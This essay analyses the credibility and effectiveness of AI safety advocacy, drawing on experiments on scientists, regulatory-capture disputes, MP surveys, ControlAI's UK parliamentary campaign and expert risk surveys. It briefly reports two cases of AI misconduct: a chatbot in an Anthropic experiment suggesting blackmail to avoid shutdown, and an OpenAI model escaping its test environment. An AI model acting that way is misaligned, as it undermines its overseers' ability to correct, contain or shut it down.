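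*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017), by the same group, then tested whether the choice of policy mattered. The researchers gave 2,453 adults a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. On a scale from 1 to 8, his credibility fell by 0.38 when he proposed compulsory flu shots, compared with an article that only described the dangers of flu. It rose by 0.29 when he proposed an uncontroversial measure on climate change, while a controversial climate measure made no difference. Part of the effect depended on how readers saw his motives, especially whether they believed he wanted to serve the public.

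Protest is riskier than a policy recommendation. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested how 2,856 Americans responded to a scientist who endorsed or joined a climate protest. Joining did no more damage to the scientist's credibility than endorsing, but neither made people less supportive of oil and gas drilling. The researchers did not measure the credibility of a scientist who stayed out of the protest, so they could not tell whether endorsing and joining both reduced it.

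In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) added that comparison in two experiments. Each participant read about one activist scientist and one non-activist. In the first experiment, with 491 people, the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist explained research to the public as a "neutral expert". In the second, with 636 people, police had arrested the activist during an attempt to block trains, while the other scientist stuck to research and teaching.

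| Activist's behaviour | Rating (scale) | Activist | Non-activist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rallies and letters to politicians | Competence (1–7) | 5.44 | 5.65 |
| Rallies and letters to politicians | Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.95 | 2.77 |
| Blocking trains | Expertise (1–7) | 5.42 | 6.24 |
| Blocking trains | Hypocrisy (1–7) | 2.49 | 1.75 |
| Blocking trains | Credibility of findings (0–10) | 6.71 | 8.15 |
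| Blocking trains | Trust in the scientist's field (1–7) | 5.13 | 5.52 |

Rallies and letters slightly reduced the scientist's credibility but not people's agreement with the message. Blocking trains reduced the scientist's credibility much more, and somewhat reduced that of other scientists in the field. The losses were greater among people who already had low trust in science, whom campaigners presumably most want to reach. Still, even the arrested scientist got favourable ratings on every measure, including a low score for hypocrisy. Reading about the two scientists one after the other may have exaggerated the contrast, since most people hear a scientist speak without an otherwise identical one for comparison.

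It isn't clear how far these results apply to AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists, mainly because they suspect AI research of causing unintended consequences. An AI researcher therefore starts with less trust to lose. But researchers found in 2024 and 2025 that views of AI scientists were less partisan than views of climate scientists, so a campaigning AI researcher may have faced less automatic hostility from conservatives. That advantage may have shrunk as liberals' and conservatives' views on AI have diverged.

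How much credibility a scientist loses seems to depend on what they ask for and how they ask for it. A computer scientist who recommends independent testing of AI models, which most people support, probably risks little. A demand to prohibit superintelligence is closer to the compulsory flu shots, and a remark about burning down laboratories is closer to the blocked trains, or worse. None of these experiments involved a scientist with shares in the industry they were discussing, so we can't infer much from them about Amodei or Altman.

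### The charge of marketing and regulatory capture

Beall and colleagues cite a long-standing finding that people trust a speaker less if they think the speaker is acting out of self-interest, and more if the speaker seems to be acting against it. An executive who calls his own product dangerous should therefore gain trust if listeners think the warning could hurt him, but his critics argue that the warning helps him.

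David Sacks made the most influential version of this charge on 14 October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fears of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. The argument is that a rich company can afford lawyers and safety teams, so rules that are a nuisance to it could ruin a small competitor. Amodei disputed the charge and aligned himself with Vice President Vance's call for AI that benefits people (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Citing Vance was shrewd because Republicans suspicious of Anthropic might still trust him.

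Regulatory capture does happen. Gizmodo points out that in the early 2020s technology companies successfully lobbied state legislatures to pass privacy laws the industry had approved.

In September 2026, calls by several chief executives for slower AI development raised suspicions about other commercial motives. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들*, explains that a slowdown would save companies enormous training costs while they kept earning money from existing products. This would especially help a company like Anthropic, which was reportedly preparing to go public. Sacks said nobody should pretend the motives were altruistic, and that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it.

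Critics on the left share the suspicion. Lennard calls talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for companies that would rather not discuss the harms they already cause. She notes that the executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. But while Sacks wants fewer rules for AI companies, she wants governments to confront them over their present conduct.

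Accusations of marketing, capture and distraction each imply something different about the effects of a warning, though people often treat them as one. If warnings are good advertising, they should attract customers or investors. But in August 2026 an investor named Baker complained that Amodei's negativity was making business difficult for AI companies (Fortune, 2026). Lennard herself mentions that AI shares fell during the September warnings. A warning could still help Anthropic, for example by attracting cautious corporate customers, while hurting the rest of the industry, but that is a narrower claim than the usual one about hype.

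One test for regulatory capture is who would bear the burden of a rule. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires safety reporting from large AI companies, and so mainly affects Anthropic and its biggest rivals. A plot against startups would more likely involve a licence that every developer needed, with standards written by the leading companies. Amodei replied to Baker that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as capture, while people outside that "bubble" see it as a limit on corporate power, and that both views are too simple.

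The distraction charge doesn't depend on motive. Lennard writes that the warnings are convenient whatever the executives believe, so proving their sincerity would not rebut her argument. Only evidence about attention and legislation could do so. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide such evidence for public opinion but not for institutions.

### How good are the replies?

Defenders of the warnings often point to people who have made sacrifices to give them. Someone who did not believe the warning would have little reason to resign from an AI company and perhaps give up shares that might have made them rich. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 and later founded a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. Jacob Coxon resigned from the company in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone.

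Sacrifices like these are good evidence of honesty, although a departing employee may gain fame or a new career. They are not evidence of competence, because people can make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. They are also evidence only about the person who made them, so Coxon's resignation can't show that Amodei, who kept his job and shares, has the same motives.

Alexander (2026) gives a different reply in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, citing a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics. If he is right, the companies did not invent the fear, and a listener who distrusts every executive still has a reason to take the risk seriously. But the companies could still be exploiting a fear that other people sincerely hold. Academics also have interests of their own. When researchers asked people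 why they might distrust climate scientists, one answer was that the scientists wanted research money.

Some safety organisations are less independent of AI companies than a university department is. Two of the movement's biggest donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Landau-Taylor (2025) adds in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct grants at the large funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now criticises the company, worries that many advocates are "too cozy" with AI companies and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. These ties mean that a nonprofit's warning about AI does not always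 independently confirm a company's, though they don't make the advocates dishonest.

Alexander also argues that the executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies, which makes it unlikely that they invented the danger to sell a product. Landau-Taylor, who thinks the safety movement's strategy has failed, gives a less flattering account. He says OpenAI's founders took from the movement the belief that superintelligence was possible and immensely powerful, and that this inspired them to try to build it. If so, they may be sincere about the danger and also have a strong financial interest in how governments respond to it.

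Finally, if safety rules favoured big AI companies, one would expect those companies to support them. In *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, Zeff (2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to endorse SB 53, and that OpenAI lobbied against it, saying it preferred uniform federal rules. Zeff adds that a truly sophisticated strategy would probably not antagonise the federal government.

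In 2025 this was a good answer to the idea of an industry-wide plot, though it never ruled out that one company expected to gain an advantage. By September 2026 it was weaker, because OpenAI and other leading companies broadly agreed that AI needed safety regulation. Sacks's challenge to the companies to stop on their own also has a weakness, because an agreement among American companies would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, Chinese competitors that were catching up quickly.

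### The interests of people who play risk down

Toscano and Stone describe Sacks as a billionaire AI investor and note that Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, sent Congress its own plan for federal AI policy. Sacks and Andreessen both want light regulation, and AI investors stand to gain from it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, calls the claim that safety is only a commercial tactic a "convenient line" for people who want faster development. Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into pro-AI super PACs by the autumn of 2025.

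The tests for company warnings also apply here. An investor who played down risk against his own financial interests would deserve extra trust, but praising AI while opposing rules doesn't go against an AI investor's interests. Andreessen would deserve more trust if he said that AI was much less capable than people thought, because that could reduce the value of what his firm owns.

The academic sceptics Melanie Mitchell and Emily Bender doubt the industry's grander claims about its products, and their arguments do not help companies raise money. So people outside the industry argue on both sides of the debate over catastrophic risk. A legislator who dismissed every sceptic as a friend of the investors would make the same mistake as one who dismissed every safety advocate as a friend of Anthropic.

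Opponents' statements are also evidence about their honesty. Zeff reports that some venture capital firms spread a rumour in 2024 that SB 1047 would send startup founders to jail, and that the Brookings Institution, a think tank, listed this among several "misrepresentations" of the bill.

OpenAI's dispute with its critics shows how easily questions about motives can be used to put pressure on people. The company sent subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents, to the nonprofit Encode and six other groups that had criticised it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that several groups had opposed OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued the company, which raised questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. The question had some basis, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit. But OpenAI also asked for Encode's communications about SB 53,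 and many nonprofit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. One of the more credible criticisms came from OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, who wrote that the subpoenas did not "seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

### Paid video creators

Some safety groups now pay creators whom audiences already like. ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026, the Inquirer reports. One video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of SciShow, Hank Green's popular science programme, got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind and planned to spend $100,000 a month. A fellowship in Berkeley supported experienced creators for eight weeks on condition that 60 per cent of what they made was about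 AI's effects on society.

The viewing figures are strong evidence of attention, but they don't show that anyone believed the warning or even watched to the end. ControlAI reached about 200 times as many people with one paid video as with its whole channel, though much of that audience would have watched whatever the creator released that week.

Chasing views can also tempt creators to exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. A viewer who later read the paper and found the title misleading might trust the next warning less.

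The creators don't always share their sponsors' fears. Green told the Inquirer that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the opposing views seriously. His doubts could make him more persuasive to people who distrust campaigners, because he isn't one himself. The payment could make him less persuasive once viewers notice it. ControlAI could test this by showing the same video to two random groups, telling only one of them who had paid for it, and asking both what they believed a few weeks later.

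## Studies of lawmakers and of the people who brief them

Messages that work on the public may not work on lawmakers, who hear from lobbyists constantly and have to defend their votes. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested messages about AI on lawmakers. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, the two Purdue University researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

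Schiff and Schiff randomly sent each office one of six emails. Some told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. All invited legislators to a webinar that December. The researchers then recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended the webinar.

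Stories increased engagement by 34 per cent compared with the control emails, and expert information increased it by 28 per cent. These are relative increases, so the change in behaviour may have been smaller than they suggest. If 50 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, for example, about 67 would have responded to a story and 64 to expert information. Although the figure for stories is higher, Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories worked as well as expertise.

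Emails about ethics got as much engagement as emails about competition. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that this was true regardless of party. Legislators responded more if their legislature had more staff and resources, or if their state had not yet passed any laws on AI.

A click shows that someone in the office, perhaps an aide, was briefly curious, but it is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. An opponent of regulation might click to find out what the other side is saying. The emails also contained no request that could lose a legislator support. The examples Schiff and Schiff give concern China and a mistaken arrest, so their results cannot show how legislators would respond to a warning about extinction.

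Even sustained attention to a subject may not change lawmakers' priorities. *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), an earlier dissertation that drew on federal policy documents, news coverage and social media, found that AI's social and ethical effects got a good deal of attention in American policy discussions. But much of that attention was superficial, and policymakers tended to treat these concerns as part of their interest in innovation and geopolitical competition.

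### When attention does not become support

Experiments on other subjects give some idea of how legislators might respond to personal stories about AI risk. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to legislators about substance use. In the first two, legislators were more likely to open the fact sheet if the sender described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. Many AI safety advocates could similarly explain why they changed careers to prevent an AI catastrophe, though they have not experienced one.

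Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could also reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. Schiff and Schiff's experiment would have missed an effect like this, because it counted clicks the same way whether the story had persuaded or annoyed the person clicking.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer came closer to measuring decisions. He worked for a caucus (a group of legislators with a shared interest) in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators in person on real bills. He explains in the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* that he prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly picked four for each legislator. This let him compare support for the same bill with and without a briefing, using roughly 300 cases in which a legislator had been briefed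 on a bill and 900 in which they had not. The interviewer introduces his work as "an optimistic account of lawmakers".

This is encouraging for people who brief legislators, but Zelizer came on behalf of the legislators' own colleagues, an advantage that most safety advocates lack. A campaign group promoting a bill it wrote may be less welcome.

*The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* (2025) finds that legislators seem to have accurate beliefs about a policy by the time they vote on it. It attributes this to the way legislatures work, not to legislators having more expertise or a greater ability to learn than the public. If that is right, an advocate might do more to inform a vote by helping to prepare a committee hearing than by spending the same time briefing individual backbenchers.

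### What British MPs think would persuade their colleagues

In January 2026 the polling company Yonder surveyed 102 British MPs for Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026). Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on how to make their case, wrote the report to help the technology industry win support for AI. Yonder showed the MPs six arguments against using more AI and asked which "would be most persuasive to MPs". A month later another firm, FocalData, asked 2,004 members of the public which of the six was the most important drawback.

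| Argument against using more AI | MPs: most persuasive to MPs (%) | Public: most important drawback (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31 | 22 |
| Unpredictable harms | 29 | 24 |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17 | 15 |
| Damage to creative industries | 10 | 13 |
| Electricity and other resources | 8 | 6 |
| Surveillance and bias | 5 | 11 |

With only 102 MPs, the survey has a random error of about eight points either way, which is too large to show which of the top two arguments came first. Together, though, they were well ahead of jobs. In the American message test, jobs did best, but the two studies asked different people different questions.

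The argument about unpredictable harms is closest to the safety advocates' case. The argument is that AI is developing faster than the rules for it and may do "large-scale or irreversible harm". Extinction does not appear in the summary of this argument, and an MP could choose the argument while thinking of a banking crisis. The MPs were also predicting what would persuade their colleagues, which may not be what they believed themselves.

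Labour and Conservative MPs gave broadly similar answers, except that 20 per cent of Labour MPs chose jobs, compared with 5 per cent of Conservatives (one of only 21 in the sample).

Yonder also asked which reassurance about AI would persuade MPs most. A third chose the claim that AI will augment more jobs than it replaces, and a quarter chose the promise to keep a human in the loop. Only 10 per cent chose the government's AI Safety Institute testing advanced models. Safety advocates count the institute among their main achievements, but few MPs seem to think its work would reassure their colleagues.

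Teneo also found that the industry badly misjudges what persuades MPs. Of 502 technology professionals, 21 per cent correctly guessed that MPs would find the argument about fraud and abuse most persuasive, hardly better than picking one of six at random. Teneo has an obvious interest in this finding, which might well lead companies to hire a consultancy. It had less to gain from reporting that MPs find safety the strongest argument against its clients' products, so that result deserves more trust.

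The survey also points to an argument the industry could use. When Yonder asked about AI's benefits to society, 64 per cent of the MPs thought faster diagnosis and better treatment in the National Health Service would be the most persuasive argument. An MP can find both this and the warning about irreversible harm convincing, and a safety advocate who seems to oppose AI in hospitals would probably lose that MP's support.

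### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, which pays video creators to spread its warnings, says that since late 2024 it has also briefed over 150 UK parliamentarians and the prime minister's office about extinction risk from superintelligence. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, describes the approach in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* as informing lawmakers "without mincing words". More than 110 lawmakers had signed the group's statement by the time of that report.

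*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an analysis by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the count had reached 125 by 5 May 2026. About three staff members did the work in Britain, starting with no contacts in Parliament. Roughly 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. lgonza and the co-author belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that collaborates with ControlAI. They declared this conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft.

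Nearly one in two is a high success rate, but it applies only to politicians who agreed to a meeting, and people who thought the subject absurd presumably declined or never replied. The rate also doesn't show how many would have signed after a softer briefing, or after only reading the statement, as some did.

lgonza compares the campaign with eight others and ranks it at or near the top for speed. The ranking depends on whom one counts. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures, and the other 93 were divided almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. That makes about 46 MPs in 16 months, or three a month. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won over 192 MPs in about five and a half years, which is also about three a month. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in a year, or about seven a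 month.

Both those campaigns had an easier start. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency when Zero Hour began, and polls showed 61 per cent support for a referendum before the People's Pledge launched. Few MPs had probably thought about superintelligence in 2024, so matching Zero Hour's pace was still impressive.

### What a signature costs

lgonza classes ControlAI's statement as a demanding request, but it asks for less than one might expect. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* mentions extinction only in its opening sentence, which reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk should be a global priority. A lawmaker can sign that without agreeing with them. The signatory's own claims are that specialised AI brings benefits, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain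 should introduce binding rules for the most powerful AI.

The statement also describes these rules as something the government has already promised, so a backbencher from the governing party can sign without openly opposing the leadership. The statement names no bill, sets no deadline and does not demand a ban. Signing still carries some risk, since ControlAI publishes supporters' names and a colleague might ridicule them for worrying about science fiction. But the 125 signatories do not necessarily all expect AI to cause human extinction.

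Lawmakers later made two stronger requests. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

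| Request | What lawmakers supported | Who put their names to it |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign statement, by May 2026 | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 lawmakers, including 32 from devolved legislatures |
| Amendment, March 2026 | An emergency power to shut down data centres or AI systems | 11 MPs as co-sponsors |
| Letter, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a push for a treaty | More than 70 MPs and peers |

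An amendment doesn't need many co-sponsors, so having 11 doesn't mean that everyone else refused. The letter is more informative because its signatories, including 15 former ministers, a former head of the civil service and politicians from several parties, supported a specific measure that the government opposed. This is good evidence that ControlAI's supporters in Parliament were not just being polite.

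But the letter also came after the news in July about the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. Some lawmakers may have signed because of that incident rather than anything ControlAI told them, or a briefing may have prepared them to take the incident seriously.

### What followed in Parliament

Lawmakers have talked more about superintelligence. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, secured a debate in the House of Lords on 8 January 2026 and asked ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction". He feared there might be only five years to act, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). In a second debate three weeks later, a peer compared superintelligence with in vitro fertilisation, which made early regulation sound like a British tradition rather than a panic. The peer argued that the Warnock committee had set a worldwide standard for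 embryo research, including a 14-day limit, long before scientists could reach that limit, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026).

ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the Lords. PauseAI UK (2026) was also active, telling Parliament that it had helped to organise a debate on AI safety among MPs in December 2025 and coordinated a letter from more than 60 politicians about companies' safety commitments. Some of the same lawmakers may have heard from both groups. Neither group's list of achievements shows what would have happened without the other.

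Ministers gave careful answers about superintelligence. In a written answer of 3 December 2025, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan said there was considerable uncertainty about it but that the possibility of its development "must be taken seriously". Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records that on 26 January the government told the Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether anyone could achieve it, and pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on emerging risks. ControlAI's supporters want the government to call superintelligence a national security threat, but it did not do so in either answer.

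On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Its definition covers systems that could seriously damage national security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, also provides for monitoring and restrictions.

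Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law, and the bill's second reading was set for 13 November. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government declined to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures against national security risks.

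Sobel is the clearest case of influence in the campaign. He wrote for PoliticsHome that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in supporting ControlAI's call for binding regulation, and he then introduced the group's own text as a bill. Parliament would not have had this bill without ControlAI. It is much less clear whether the campaign has changed any government decisions. The narrower measures might be a response to pressure from MPs, to the summer's security incidents, or to advice that ministers would have received anyway.

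The campaign's supporters also want different things. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, interviewed Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads ControlAI's effort in Parliament. For her, success means recognising superintelligence as a security threat and putting guardrails in place, but also "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. She worries about dependence on American and Chinese models. ControlAI might object to another country racing to build powerful AI, although Britain could invest in specialised AI and still support a ban on superintelligence.

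### Can advocates still pass as neutral experts?

In 2023 politicians knew they did not understand AI, so advocates who explained it to them could add their own warnings and proposals. By early 2025, Leicht argues, politicians knew somewhat more about AI, but less than they thought, so they had less use for advocates' explanations. Politicians who wrongly believe they are experts are also harder to brief than those who admit they know nothing.

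Schiff and Schiff's finding on states without AI laws fits Leicht's argument, since legislators with less experience of the subject were more interested in learning about it. But the study compared different states at one time, and testing the argument would require following the same legislators as they became more experienced.

Leicht also thinks advocates can no longer tailor their case to each party. In 2023 they could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about the power of technology companies. Now a Republican is likely to recognise a proposal as something Democrats wanted last year, so renaming AI safety "AI security" will not help unless the proposals change too. Leicht wants advocates to decide which of their 2023 demands they would give up.

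A reader who commented on the essay saw a parallel in the nuclear test ban debate of the 1950s and early 1960s. Scientists relied on their expertise to argue for a ban. Opponents then produced equally qualified scientists who doubted that a ban would work, which weakened the case for it and damaged scientists' reputation for objectivity. Eminent AI researchers also disagree in public, so an advocate who relies on Hinton's authority should expect a legislator to cite another eminent researcher who disagrees with him.

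Even so, AI does not have to become a fixed party issue. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators in 44 states and studied debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four potential triggers of partisan conflict over an issue that at first seemed bipartisan. If conflict depends on such triggers, a bill's design could matter as much as its promoters' reputations. The survey reached fewer than one in fifty state legislators, so the case studies are probably more informative than the survey percentages.

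### Plain warnings

ControlAI does not claim to be neutral. It openly tells lawmakers that superintelligence could cause human extinction and asks them to publicly support binding regulation. Miotti argues that politicians can't act on a danger that nobody has described to them honestly. An adviser who talks only about cybersecurity while privately fearing extinction also risks looking deceptive when that fear becomes known, and may leave the politician with rules that do nothing to address the risk of extinction.

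The signatures are evidence for this approach. ControlAI recruited nearly all of its supporters after the Paris summit, when Leicht was describing the old strategy as finished, and they came from several parties. This contradicts the idea that lawmakers dismiss anyone with a known agenda, but not Leicht's narrower claim that advocates have lost the advantages of seeming neutral. Leicht was also writing mainly about the United States, where AI safety had become associated with the Biden administration, an association British MPs did not have to overcome.

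ControlAI's record doesn't show whether plainness was the reason for its success, because it didn't give a comparable group of lawmakers a milder message. The statement presents superintelligence as a threat to national security, and Sobel's speech to MPs was largely about sovereignty. He described superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and urged colleagues to "take back control", a slogan from the Brexit referendum. Lawmakers may have responded to the extinction warning, to the security argument or to three well-prepared staff members who kept asking for meetings.

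### Broad coalitions

Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that neither expertise nor plain speaking will be enough against an industry with so much money. According to Transformer, he argues that Congress will eventually pass AI legislation and that organised groups of voters will shape it. He expects the concerns of safety advocates who stay out of ordinary politics to be "left out". He blames lost jobs, surveillance and data centres on the same small group of investors and executives, who he says answer to nobody.

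Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop extinction risk from its legislation. He adds that the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular campaign could destroy both. He is equally wary of broad state AI bills and of alliances with environmentalists against data centres or with established businesses worried about AI's effect on the labour market, even if these would bring a quick victory.

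Experiments with members of the public support McCoy's view that jobs and children move people more than extinction does. The evidence on lawmakers is thinner. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza estimates produced five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails for each supporter. By contrast, about half of the group's meetings with unconvinced politicians produced a supporter. But the emails were about superintelligence and came from people on a campaign's mailing list. A trade union or a parents' group might get a different response from an MP who needs its members' votes.

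Climate policy offers the most encouraging example for a broad coalition. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began the Big Ask, a campaign for a law requiring Britain to cut its emissions. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, more than 100 organisations joined, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The Climate Change Act followed in 2008. The organisations had different concerns, but they all asked for the same bill, which made it hard for politicians to satisfy them with something else.

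lgonza's other examples are less encouraging. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters for its climate campaign before the 2024 election, but only 10,315 emails to candidates came out of it. The Conservative Environment Network took 15 years to build a group of more than 130 MPs and was left with 49 after that election. A movement that relies on one party, as Leicht notes that safety advocates might be tempted to do, can lose most of its friends in a night.

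### How to settle the dispute

Advocates could test much of this on the lawmakers they already meet. ControlAI could randomly assign willing politicians to receive either a plain warning about extinction or a briefing about jobs and children, then ask both groups to support the same bill. It could record who signs, who co-sponsors an amendment and how they vote a year later. Zelizer's experiment shows that legislators will tolerate this kind of design.

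The sample would be small. If ControlAI split 160 meetings evenly between the two briefings and about half of the politicians signed, it could reliably detect only a gap of around 22 percentage points or more, such as 60 per cent against 38. Several organisations would have to pool their meetings to detect a smaller gap. They might hesitate to give half of their audience the briefing they think is worse, though they don't yet know which briefing works better.

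To learn whether a coalition keeps its original aim, researchers would have to follow actual bills from first draft to final vote and see which provisions on frontier AI it defends when legislators offer it something easier, such as age limits for chatbots. An experiment on briefings would not show this. Leicht's fear is exaggerated if those provisions regularly survive, but he is right if the coalition accepts the easier offer and stops pushing for them, even if the resulting law is popular and does some good.

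## Expert surveys and the record of past predictions

A legislator who hears eminent AI researchers contradict each other might reasonably ask what the rest of the field thinks and whose past predictions were right. Individual estimates are little help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists named experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe, which range from below 0.01 per cent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 per cent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent. He and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for related work, so both advocates and sceptics can cite a prizewinner.

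### What AI researchers say about catastrophe

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in October 2023 to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered each participant $50, and 2,778 people (15 per cent) responded. Every respondent received a question about the long-run effect of machines that outperform people at every task, and one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

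| Outcome | Median probability (%) | Share giving at least 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction | 5 | 38 |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5 | 47 |
| The same, because people cannot control AI | 10 | 51 |
| The same, within 100 years | 5 | 41 |

The estimates in the second and third rows cannot both be right, because the third is higher and losing control is only one way for AI to cause extinction. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording clearly affected the answers. It affected predicted dates even more. Respondents gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *job* by 2116. The 5 per cent estimate is best read as small but too large to ignore.

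The survey's response rate was 15 per cent, so its results could be biased if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, responds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, which is hard to explain if the result came from people already committed to worrying about AI. Some doubt remains because people working in industry were less likely to reply than academics, and because two funders that support work on AI catastrophe paid for the research. Grace points out that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias.

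The survey's age is a bigger problem, because the respondents had seen no model later than GPT-4. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a newer survey, from May and June 2026. The institute regularly questions a hand-picked panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It asked them how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100. The median expert put the chance at 2 per cent if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 per cent if AI can by then match or beat the best people at mental and physical work.

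A panel of 272 experts from 37 countries sounded much more alarmed. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), they rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds in late 2025, and gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. But according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of the same word requires about 800 million deaths, and its median expert put the chance of that by 2030 at 1 per cent even with rapid progress.

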